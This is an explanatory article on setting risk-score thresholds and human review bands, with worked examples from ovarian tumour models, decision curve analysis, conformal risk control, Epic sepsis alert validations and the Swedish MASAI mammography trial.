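Wynants and colleagues use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They measure the harm of each outcome as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness. They estimate 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a detected one, 5 for needless surgery on a benign tumour and 0 for a benign tumour left alone. The threshold is then 5 ÷ (5 + 95 − 15), or about 6%.

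Researchers often let the data choose instead, for example by taking the threshold that produces the fewest wrong labels. For ADNEX, that threshold is 31%. In the dataset, 41% of the patients had cancer, and the published sensitivities and specificities imply roughly these results per 1,000 patients:

| Threshold | Cancers found | Cancers missed | Benign tumours flagged | Deaths and severe illness |
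|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 402 | 8 | 230 | 80 |
| 31% | 361 | 49 | 89 | 105 |
| 50% | 312 | 98 | 59 | 143 |

The 31% threshold gives 100 fewer wrong labels than the 6% threshold, but about 25 more patients die or become severely ill. Counting wrong labels treats a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad, which few doctors would agree with. A threshold chosen this way also depends on the sample, so when datasets are small, a new one may give a very different threshold.

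### A band between two thresholds

A system that can act without a person needs two thresholds. It closes cases that score below the lower one and acts by itself on cases that score above the upper one. The scores in between form the review band.

The classic rule for the band comes from a 1970 paper by Chow on pattern recognition. Let h be the cost of handing a case to a person, as a fraction of the cost of an error. A system that picks the likelier of two labels is wrong with a probability equal to the smaller of p and 1 − p. Handing the case over is cheaper when that probability exceeds h, which is to say when

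h < p < 1 − h

With h = 0.2, a person reviews the cases between 20% and 80%. If h is 0.5 or more, the band disappears, since even a coin toss costs no more than a review. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which part of the scale a case is in, not on its exact probability.

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) states the same rule for legal cases and adds that the thresholds should differ when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose a bank loses 5,000 when it lets a fraudulent payment through and 500 when it blocks an honest one, while a review costs 50 and always gives the right answer. The bank should pass a payment without review if the risk of fraud is below 50 ÷ 5,000, or 1%. It should block a payment without review only if the chance that it is honest is below 50 ÷ 500,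 or 10%, which means the risk of fraud is above 90%. It should review payments with a risk between 1% and 90%.

Chow's rule takes the probabilities as given, but *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says they cannot be known exactly in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when the estimates are wrong, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and handovers. It proposes a separate threshold for each class. The 2018 paper works from the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and it limits the share of cases that the system may hand over.

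Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived the same band independently for medicine. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* advises doctors to withhold treatment below a "testing" threshold, treat without further testing above a "test-treatment" threshold, and test only in between. The test corresponds to the human reviewer, and its reliability and risks determine the band's width. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, objects that this model assumes a test with fixed sensitivity and specificity. Many tests return a number, and the best cutoff for a positive result depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Ignoring this leads to too little testing. Similarly, if reviewers can demand more or less evidence depending on the risk of the case, a calculation with a single fixed d would make the review band too narrow.

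*A Tale of Two Thresholds*, by Nowak, Opalek and colleagues, simulates how a band behaves when the model or the reviewer fails. The task was to screen titles and abstracts for systematic reviews, which collect all the studies on a medical question. Software used a classifier's score to decide whether to include, exclude or postpone each study. The researchers, who all work at the company Evidence Prime, tuned the strategy on 60 Cochrane reviews and tested it on 100 others.

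| Scenario | Sensitivity | Records left for manual review |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic human errors | at least 95% | 2–3% |
| Model trained on random labels | 97.5% | 12.6% |
| People and model make the same errors | below 90% | few |

The evidence here is a May 2026 conference abstract about simulated reviewers, and its classifier was deliberately weak and not a language model. When the model was worthless, the review band widened and reviewers did more of the work, so few relevant studies were lost. It was more dangerous when reviewers' decisions followed the model's, because sensitivity fell sharply while few postponed records or disagreements appeared to warn anyone. A review band therefore protects against uncertain model scores, but much less against reviewers who make the same mistakes as the model.

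### Is the flag worth having at all?

A threshold can be the best available for a given score and still do more harm than good. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers introduced in 2006, tests for this by counting false flags in units of true ones:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × [t ÷ (1 − t)]

Here n is the number of cases and t is the threshold probability, the lowest risk at which someone would act. The fraction t ÷ (1 − t) is the harm of a false positive relative to the benefit of a true positive. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. The odds at 20% are 1 to 4, so he regards a missed cancer as four times as harmful as a needless biopsy.

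The system in the earlier example scores 10,000 cases at a base rate of 1% and flags 90 true cases and 495 harmless ones. If the people in charge would act on a case with a 1% risk, each false flag counts for 1/99 of a true one. The 495 false flags then cancel five of the 90 true ones, leaving a net benefit of 85 per 10,000 cases. Reviewing every case would have a net benefit of zero, because the 9,900 false flags would cancel all 100 true ones. If they would act only at a risk of 20%, each false flag counts for a quarter of a true one. The system's net benefit is then about −34, so they would do better to switch it off.

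A flag has a positive net benefit only if its PPV, here 15%, is higher than t. If t is below about 0.1%, the ten misses matter so much that reviewing everything is better. The system is therefore useful to people whose t is between about 0.1% and 15%.

A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds t, alongside lines for acting on everyone and acting on no one. *Developing a practical machine learning model to predict post implantation syndrome*, about a complication of aneurysm repair, reports a net benefit of 6.7 per 100 patients at a threshold of 20%, and 5.9 in a later group of patients. Treating everyone would have had a net benefit of −4.0.

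The threshold t, on the curve's horizontal axis, describes what the user cares about, so Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest labelling that axis "preference". The curve is easy to misread as a way of finding the best threshold. *Machine Learning Models for Sepsis*, for example, defines the optimal threshold as the one with the highest net benefit. For a calibrated model, net benefit can only fall as t rises, because false flags carry more weight. The curve is therefore highest at t = 0, where false flags carry no weight and the best policy is to flag everyone.

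Net benefit can also measure how much less useful a model is at a given threshold when it is poorly calibrated. *Explainable, modality-adaptive radiomics for MGMT methylation prediction in high-grade glioma*, a paper on a brain tumour marker, reports that recalibrating the model with Platt scaling raised net benefit from 0.143 to 0.264 at an unchanged threshold of 0.575.

The formula gives every false flag the same weight, so it is useful only to the extent that t suits the action taken after a flag. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts death in hospital among neurological intensive-care patients. Its decision curve looked favourable, yet nearly 70% of the patients it classed as high-risk survived to discharge. A false flag does little harm if it leads to closer observation, but if doctors withdraw life support because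 of it, the patient may die. The paper therefore warns against using the threshold to limit treatment.

### Fixing the miss rate

Many organisations start from a target, such as catching 95% of true cases, instead of weighing the consequences of different errors. They take a set of known true cases, sort them by score and place the threshold so that 5% of them fall below it.

The sensitivity target does not specify how many harmless cases the threshold will flag. In the ADNEX data, lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% raises sensitivity from 93% to 97% and flags about four more benign tumours for each additional cancer found. Going from 97% to 98% flags about 13 more for each additional cancer. Finding the last 2% requires flagging every patient, which adds about 44 benign tumours for each additional cancer. These figures are approximate because they come from rounded percentages, but in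 general, the higher the target already is, the more harmless cases each further point adds.

A target also needs enough data behind it. With 200 known true cases, 5% would allow ten misses, but a threshold fitted so closely to those 200 will on average miss slightly more than 5% of new cases. Conformal risk control corrects for this. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the smallest λ for which

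[n ÷ (n + 1)] × R(λ) + B ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

Here λ sets the level of caution, and a higher value flags more cases. R(λ) is the average loss on n known cases, B is the largest loss a single case can cause, and α is the limit on the expected loss. The extra term B ÷ (n + 1) allows for the next case causing the largest possible loss.

For the miss rate, each true case has a loss of 1 if it falls below the threshold and 0 if it doesn't, so B = 1. If k of the known cases fall below, the condition becomes

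(k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

With n = 200 and α = 5%, (k + 1) ÷ 201 must be at most 0.05, so k can be at most 9. The organisation sorts the 200 scores and sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest, leaving nine below it.

This works because a new true case from the same source as the other 200 is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the order. The threshold misses it only if it lands in one of the ten lowest places, which has a probability of 10 ÷ 201, or 4.98%. No assumption about the model is needed, and it may be poorly calibrated or bad at ranking. A bad model results in a low threshold and a long queue. With fewer than 19 known true cases, even k = 0 fails the condition, and the rule sends everything to review.

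### What the guarantee leaves out

The 5% is an average over many possible sets of 200 cases as well as over new cases, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. An organisation has only one set, and in about 45% of sets the resulting threshold would have a true miss rate above 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on images of polyps in the gut, with a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so individual splits often exceeded the limit.

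An organisation that wants 95% confidence in its own threshold can leave at most four of the 200 known cases below it, rather than nine, by the binomial formula. Very low limits require far more data. Lonkar calculates that showing an error rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 2,995 independent cases with no errors.

The method also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the known cases and the new one could have come in any order without changing the probabilities. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) names this as a limitation because real data may violate it. For example, fraudsters change their methods, and a clinic may open its messaging app to a new group of patients. The known true cases may also be a biased sample. If an organisation learned of them because an earlier system flagged them, cases with low scores will be missing, and the guarantee will cover only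 the kind of case that the earlier system could find. Finding the others requires audits below the threshold. *ReCIRC* (2026) adds that the data used to train the model must be independent of the data used to set the threshold.

A further condition is that more caution never increases the loss. The threshold's own miss rate meets this condition, because lowering the threshold never unflags a case. The miss rate of the whole review process may not, because a lower threshold lengthens the queue, and tired reviewers can overlook more. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to losses that violate the condition, provided the procedure is stable, which roughly means that adding or removing one case hardly changes its result.

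A limit on the miss rate across all true cases also may not hold within each group of them. Suppose 180 of the 200 known emergencies are messages in English and 20 are in Polish. All nine misses could be in Polish, a miss rate of 45% in that group, and the overall limit would still hold. The clinic could set a separate threshold for each language, but it would need at least 19 known emergencies in each. With only 20 in Polish, it would have to set the Polish threshold low enough to catch all of them.

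An experiment by Saka, who works at JudicialMind, shows how hard it is to guarantee accuracy for small groups. The task was to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in each of 1,000 judgments. The Court had found one in about 90% of them. Saka set a separate threshold for each outcome so that at least 95% of automatic decisions of each kind would be correct, with only a 5% chance of missing that target. The system decided 14% of cases automatically, and 96.8% of those decisions were correct. Over 200 random splits of the data, accuracy fell below the target in 1.5% of splits for the common outcome but in 46% for the rare one. Saka attributes the high failure rate to having too few cases of the rare outcome in each split.

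The method guarantees even less for an individual patient. If her symptoms resemble none of the 200 known cases, the chance of missing her case may be far higher than 5%, and no calculation on those cases can show this.

### When the number of reviewers sets the threshold

A clinic may decide that a nurse should review every message with a risk above 1%, then find that its nurse has time for only three a day. It has to send the nurse the three messages with the highest scores, so the effective threshold is the third-highest score on that day's list. Suppose that score is 0.20 on a quiet Sunday and 0.55 on a Monday after a holiday. The postnatal message with a score of 0.34 would reach the nurse on Sunday but wait in the routine queue on Monday, even though the patient's risk and the clinic's settings are the same on both days.

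*Beyond predictive metrics* describes a simulation in which a provider picks the two patients with the highest predicted risk of readmission each day, leaving out those already picked, so only the order of the scores matters. The simulation, which *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* reports in full, compared a model that used laboratory results (AUROC 0.85) with one that did not (0.73). The provider saw about the same number of patients with either, but the model with laboratory results ranked them better, which led to many more correctly predicted readmissions and saved more money.

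A limit on capacity changes the cost of a review. Suppose L = 5,000, the reviewer is perfect, and the last case to get a place has a risk of 4%. Giving that place to another case forgoes an expected saving of 200, so the real cost of the place is 200, even if the reviewer's time costs only 50. Similarly, Wynants and colleagues note that where waiting lists are long, false positives may deserve more weight because they delay treatment for patients who need it.

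Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, build resource limits into decision curve analysis. In one example, an intensive-care unit has only three free beds, and this shortage reduces the net benefit of a model that recommends admission. If the hospital can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk, it recovers some of the lost benefit, but with a higher penalty for each false positive. The hospital can do this calculation before it starts using the model, and the result may show that extra beds would help more than a better model.

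On a very quiet day, a pure "top three" rule sends the nurse messages that are not worth her time. A better rule is to review the highest scores up to capacity, but only those above the cost threshold, and to record how many cases above it had to wait. Lonkar treats capacity as one of several constraints, alongside limits on critical errors. If no threshold satisfies them all, the system does not qualify for automatic processing, and nobody may relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

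Queues that run day and night need more than a daily list. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month in 2023 and had about 15,000 reviewers, or roughly four million posts per reviewer each month. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Gocmen and colleagues, 2021) applies queueing theory and simulation to the company's human review system. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) argues that the usual pair of fixed thresholds works badly for such queues. The queue overflows and reviews come too late when many borderline posts arrive at once, and when few arrive, reviewers sit idle while the software makes mistakes they could have prevented.

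Their rule compares the loss that a review would prevent with the length of the queue. Suppose 30% of posts of a certain type are harmful, each causing 10 units of harm an hour, and the rest are benign, each providing 2 units of value an hour. Keeping a post of this type causes an average of 3 units of harm an hour, while removing it loses an average of 1.4 units of value, so without a review the software should remove it. A review would prevent that loss, which adds up to 14 units over a post's ten-hour life. The rule sends the post to a person if the total loss, multiplied by a weight, exceeds the number of posts of the same type already waiting. With a weight of 1, the post gets a review if fewer than 14 are ahead of it.

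The rule also differs from a threshold on average harm. A post that is almost certainly slightly harmful may be close to the border, but reviewing it prevents little harm. A post of a kind that is usually fine but occasionally disastrous may look safe on average and still be worth reviewing. In simulations by Lykouris and Weng, the rule did substantially better than rules that ignore the queue. Their model assumes that reviewers are always right, so the gains may be smaller with real reviewers.

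### Can anyone put a price on a missed case?

The cost rule needs a value for L, and critics object that no value can be justified. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on radiotherapy, says that the "profit" of a true positive and the "loss" of a false one are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. There is no obvious common unit for a death and ten minutes of a nurse's time. The person harmed by a false flag is also rarely the person saved by a true one. Lonkar, whose own rule depends on L, accepts monetary estimates only where evidence supports them, and otherwise recommends severity classes and hard limits on critical errors.

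The usual answer is that every threshold implies a relative weight for false negatives and false positives, whether or not anyone has thought about it. According to *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, a threshold of p treats one false negative as equivalent to (1 − p) ÷ p false positives.

| Threshold | Needless escalations treated as equivalent to one miss |
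|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 70% | 0.43 |

The last row is for the clinic, which uses a threshold of 0.70. If its scores are calibrated, this threshold implies that a needless call to the duty nurse is more than twice as bad as an emergency left in the routine queue. The clinic would presumably reject that judgment if it saw it written down, and may have chosen 0.70 only because it sounded high. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* warns that memorable round numbers in medical guidelines can be far from the threshold with the lowest risk.

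This reply works against anyone who hopes to avoid the trade-off by not stating it. Setting a hard limit on misses doesn't avoid it either. Requiring 98% sensitivity from ADNEX instead of 97% means flagging about 13 more benign tumours for each additional cancer found. But the reply doesn't establish how many false alarms to accept for each additional case found, or who should decide, and Wynants and colleagues note that doctors and patients tend to value these outcomes differently. The reply also needs care when the score is miscalibrated or capacity sets the threshold. The implied number of false alarms per additional case then depends on the share of true cases among those just above the threshold, and it can change from day to day without anyone having chosen it.

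In practice, a rough range is often enough, and it can be set without assigning monetary values. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking how many false positives people would tolerate to find one true case. If 16 needless operations are acceptable for one detected ovarian cancer, the threshold is 1 ÷ 17, or 6%. Someone more afraid of missing a cancer might go down to 1%, and for severe illness the threshold rarely needs to be above 50%. The clinic's staff might disagree over whether a missed emergency is as bad as ten needless calls or five hundred. Either way, the postnatal message should go to the nurse, because its calibrated score of 0.34 is above the threshold for any ratio over two.

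## What do hospital alerts and cancer screening show about false alarms and misses?

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so many American hospitals run software that scores patients for sepsis risk and alerts staff when a score crosses a threshold. A large Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening used similar scores to decide whether one radiologist or two examined a woman's X-ray images. Researchers have measured the error rates of both escalation paths by comparing the scores with what later happened to the patients.

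### One sepsis model, four thresholds

Epic Systems, an electronic health records company, released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 and a second version in 2022. Hospitals can tune version 2 on their own past patients' records. By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 of the model on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems, starting when each system switched it on. The model gave every patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A visit counted as a sepsis case if the record showed a suspected infection (a culture of body fluid and at least two doses of antibiotics) and worsening organ function. About 3.3% of visits met this definition.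 The researchers ignored all scores after the onset of sepsis and treated a visit as flagged if any earlier score reached the threshold. To compare the sites on equal terms, they set each site's threshold to catch 60% of its sepsis cases.

| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
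| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Base rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| False flags per true one | about 7 | about 3 | 3 | 4 |

The miss rate was fixed at 40% at every site, and between 74% and 87% of the flags were still false. The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, but a larger share of flags were false there than in Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common.

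If all four systems had used a threshold of 37, Emory would still have caught 60% of its cases. Michigan would have missed more than 40%, perhaps far more, because it needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60%. If all four had used 14, the other three would have caught more cases than they did at their own thresholds, but they would also have flagged more patients who didn't have the condition.

Differences in base rates can't explain why the thresholds were so far apart. If septic patients looked alike everywhere and the same formula scored them, 60% of them would exceed the same score at every site, however many patients there didn't have sepsis. So the septic patients or the scoring scales must have differed, and probably both did. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at recognising sepsis that patients arrive with than sepsis that develops in hospital, and only 39% of Michigan's cases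 began in the emergency department, against 72% of Emory's. Each site had also tuned the model on its own patients, so a score of 14 came from different versions of the formula at Michigan and Emory. The study shows that local tuning did not give the four sites a common scale, but it can't show how much the thresholds would differ for an untuned model.

Setting a local threshold corrects only part of the problem. At the same sensitivity, Michigan's model flagged patients without the condition about four times as often as MetroHealth's did. Changing the threshold can't fix that difference, because it comes from how well each model ranks patients by risk.

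The 60% also leaves out patients who became septic in the first hour without a blood count. The researchers excluded them because Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that hour unless a blood count is available. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If they count as misses, the Michigan threshold caught about 42% of all cases, and the thresholds at the other sites caught between 48% and 54%.

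Version 1 did worse at every site. With the threshold again set to catch 60% of cases, its PPV ranged from 7% to 14%, and its AUROC from 0.65 to 0.84. Its inputs included antibiotics, so it could alert a doctor to an infection the doctor already suspected. To test whether version 2 had the same weakness, Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. Its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, and the median warning for correctly flagged patients came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order.

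These results depend on a definition of sepsis that requires treatment, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated is counted as not having it. The alerts were also live, so an alert could prompt the cultures and antibiotics that made a patient meet the definition, which would make the alert look correct. The share of patients with sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch to version 2, which makes a large effect less likely, though version 1 was already sending alerts at the same sites.

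### Counting patients or counting alerts

The figures above count each visit once, but nurses and doctors deal with individual alerts, and the median patient in Michigan received 93 scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the Tufts hospitals around Boston, shows that the same model looks good or poor depending on whether one counts patients or individual predictions.

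The data covered 31,951 hospitalisations in 2024, of which 1,049 involved sepsis. Version 2 ran silently, so it could not influence treatment. The hospitals had not tuned it, and the researchers used the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

The patient-level analysis used one score for each hospitalisation. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest score of the whole stay. In the prediction-level analysis, the researchers compared the highest score from the past two hours with whether sepsis began in the next eight. They repeated this every hour, starting two hours after admission. They calculated the error rates separately for each hour after admission, then averaged them, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

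| | Per patient | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | about 4% |
| False alerts per true one | about 6 | about 24 |

Counting per patient and counting per prediction can give different results for the same patient. Suppose a patient develops sepsis 60 hours after admission. Her score is above 25 at the hourly checks from hour 5 to hour 14, falls, and is above 25 again from hour 55 to hour 59. Per patient, she is one true positive because her score was above 25 at some point in the eight hours before sepsis, and the ten early alerts are not counted. Per prediction, the ten early alerts are false positives, the five late alerts are true positives, and the checks at hours 52, 53 and 54 are misses.

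Short stays among patients without sepsis also make the patient-level figures look better. These patients stayed a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so they had little time to set off a false alert. Tuttle and colleagues also object that no one could choose the scores this way in practice, because nobody on the ward knows in advance which eight hours come before sepsis. But the results of their own method depend on the chosen window and are harder to interpret clinically.

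The drop from 0.86 to 0.62 is probably larger than most hospitals would see. At the four sites in the study by Wong and colleagues, AUROC per prediction was 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis beginning within 12 hours. Tuttle and colleagues cite another validation of a locally tuned model, in which AUROC fell only from 0.89 per hospitalisation to 0.84 per prediction. The Boston model was untuned, which may explain much of the difference. Calculating AUROC separately for each hour may also have lowered it, because it then doesn't reflect the model's ability to distinguish a patient who has just arrived from one who has been in hospital for days.

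PPV per alert, by contrast, was low everywhere. At the thresholds in the table for the four health systems, staff would have to check 24 to 69 high scores to find one followed by sepsis within four hours, and 21 to 35 to find one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. If sepsis at any later point in the stay counted, they would have to check only four to eight.

Whether to count flags per patient or per alert depends on the action they trigger. If a flag puts a patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, it makes sense to count one flag per patient. If it interrupts a doctor to prompt immediate treatment, each alert should be assessed separately, because each must be worth the interruption. By the net-benefit rule, an alert with a PPV of 4% helps only staff who would want to act at a risk below 4%. Staff might reasonably glance at a chart at so low a risk, but not start a course of antibiotics.

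The time window had a similar effect on results for version 1. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston during 2023. At Epic's recommended threshold of 6, an alert appeared in 7,183 visits. The patient had sepsis at some point in the stay in 2,253 of these visits (31%), but sepsis followed the alert within six hours in only 550 (7.6%). The paper reports a sensitivity of 14.7% for the six-hour window, which excludes 1,703 patients whose sepsis came before the alert or more than six hours after it. When they are included, sensitivity falls to 10% of the 5,433 sepsis cases.

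In about half of the visits with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero. Such an alert does not help a doctor who is already treating the patient. Ostermayer and colleagues also simulated an alert that fired at random, which had a specificity of 95.5%, compared with 95.3% for the model. High specificity is therefore not evidence of skill here, just as high accuracy was not in Finley's tornado forecasts.

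### Why muting made the alerts worse

Staff who see too many false alerts may stop responding, so many hospitals mute repeat alerts for some hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, AUROC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

Suppose a hospital patient sets off an alert at 2 a.m. and becomes septic at 11 a.m. If an alert counts as correct only when sepsis begins within eight hours, this one is false because sepsis is nine hours away. It also silences the system until 10 a.m. Any alert from 3 a.m. onwards would have been correct, but staff receive none until an hour before onset.

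The Boston data fit this pattern. In the first two hours after admission, 13.6% of scores were high enough for an alert, compared with about 2% to 3% later, so many muted periods would begin soon after arrival. Muting would do the most harm then, because 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission. Tuttle and colleagues offer this as the likely explanation but did not test it separately. Muting changed neither the score nor the threshold, so in the scheme of five faults the additional harm comes from the action attached to an alert.

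The alert at 2 a.m. may not have been wasted, since a nurse who examined the patient then might have kept a closer watch all night. The alert counts as false only because the window was set at eight hours. *Predicting sepsis onset using a machine learned causal probabilistic network algorithm* (Valik, Ward and colleagues, 2023), an older study with a longer window, supports this objection. It counted an alarm as correct if sepsis began within 48 hours and silenced further alarms for the same period. Its model, SepsisFinder, had an AUROC of 0.95, and 0.94 when alarms were silenced for only 24 hours. The model and the patients were different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the window, but it shows that a model can still rank patients well when repeat alarms are silenced.

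SepsisFinder still produced 2.5 false alarms for each true one at a threshold that caught 20% of cases, and 9.9 at a threshold that caught 85%. Muting alerts doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. Wong and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours at their four sites and found far fewer alerts, but the share that were correct (the positive predictive value, or PPV) stayed low.

A hospital that mutes repeat alerts should therefore test the whole system with muting turned on, not only the score. It also has to decide how long an alert remains useful. Muting for a long time may do little harm if the first alert leads to a lasting change in care, but if staff dismiss that alert after a glance, muting removes the warning they will need later.

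### A score that adds a second reader

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). The Swedish trial MASAI tested whether software called Transpara could identify which mammograms need two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with Transpara. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software's score worked.

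The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. The vendor had set the scale so that each whole number would cover about a tenth of all mammograms, but only 7.2% received a 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas in the image. Readers could see the score from the start but were instructed to turn on the marks only after reading the image themselves. About 1% of mammograms carried an "extra-high risk" label, and readers were to recall the women with that label for further examination unless the finding was obviously false.

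*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and the other counts come from Hernström and colleagues.

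| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalls without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| PPV of a recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In the MASAI trial, where a risk score changed how mammograms were read, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with only seven more false recalls. The sepsis studies have no comparable results, partly because they had a different purpose. Wong and colleagues measured the accuracy of alerts rather than their effect on patients.

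### Did the trial reduce missed cancers?

The trial mainly tested whether AI support would let more interval cancers through. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the result just meets that standard. The phrase "fewer missed cancer cases" in Lund University's headline is true of the counts, but chance could easily produce a difference of 11 cases. An expert panel also describes the reduction as non-significant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

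The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger. Screening found 338 of 420 known cancers with AI (80.5%) and 262 of 355 without (73.8%), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the gain comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening rather than from the drop in interval cancers. Some of these additional cancers may be overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have made the woman ill. Detecting such cancers raises the measured sensitivity without benefiting the women who have them.

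Hernström and colleagues argue that most of the additional cancers mattered. They were mainly small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the number of low-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts did not rise. However, 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. Later screening rounds could help show whether the additional cancers mattered. If the software helps find dangerous cancers earlier, fewer advanced ones should appear in those rounds.

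### Most high scores were not cancer

MASAI did well even though a score of 10 was not a precise flag for cancer. The software gave that score to 3,800 women, while screening and follow-up together found 420 cancers in the whole AI group. Even if every woman with cancer had scored 10, at least 89% of the women with that score would have had no known cancer. The radiologists dismissed most of these flags. They recalled only 2.1% of all women in the group and 38.9% of those with an extra-high score, although their instructions favoured recall.

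Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, studied what triggers such scores. They ran two other AI models on 130,031 Norwegian mammograms and defined a high score as one in the top 5%. Just under 90% of the high-scoring mammograms did not show cancer. Two radiologists then reviewed 120 high-scoring mammograms that showed cancer and 120 that both models had scored high but that came from women with no cancer in the following six years.

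In the harmless group, about 70% of the marked areas were small calcium deposits with no visible lump, compared with 25% among the cancers. A star-shaped lump appeared in 29% of the cancers and in none of the harmless mammograms. The radiologists judged 93% of the harmless mammograms normal when they had earlier images of the same woman, compared with 58% when they had none. Neither model could use earlier images, so many false flags may come from this missing data. A model that could detect whether a deposit had changed might rank mammograms better.

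The study can't show how well radiologists would correct high scores in ordinary work, because the reviewers knew which group had no cancer and two radiologists had already passed the cancer-free mammograms at screening.

Most of the cancers that radiologists find at screening receive a high score. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* used the same version of Transpara as MASAI on mammograms from one Norwegian county. Of 949 cancers found at screening, 880 scored 10 and 26 scored 7 or lower. Of 305 interval cancers, 122 also scored 10, on mammograms that had not led to a diagnosis at the time.

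Most women with a score of 10 have no cancer, so if radiologists trusted a 10 more often to catch cancers like those 122, they would also make many more false recalls. Other interval cancers would not be caught at any threshold. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a review of 46 interval cancers on a newer, layered type of image, found that 19 had scored between 1 and 7. Radiologists who re-examined those 19 judged 12 of them to have been truly negative at screening.

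### What made the routing work better?

A better score does not obviously explain the difference between cancer screening and sepsis alerts. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports an AUROC of 0.928 for a later version of Transpara when interval cancers are included. Epic's sepsis model reached 0.92 at MetroHealth, although that figure counts one score per visit, which makes the model look better. The screening flags were also no more precise than the sepsis alerts. At most 11% of the exams with a risk score of 10 in MASAI were cancers, while the sepsis model's PPV per visit was 13% to 26%.

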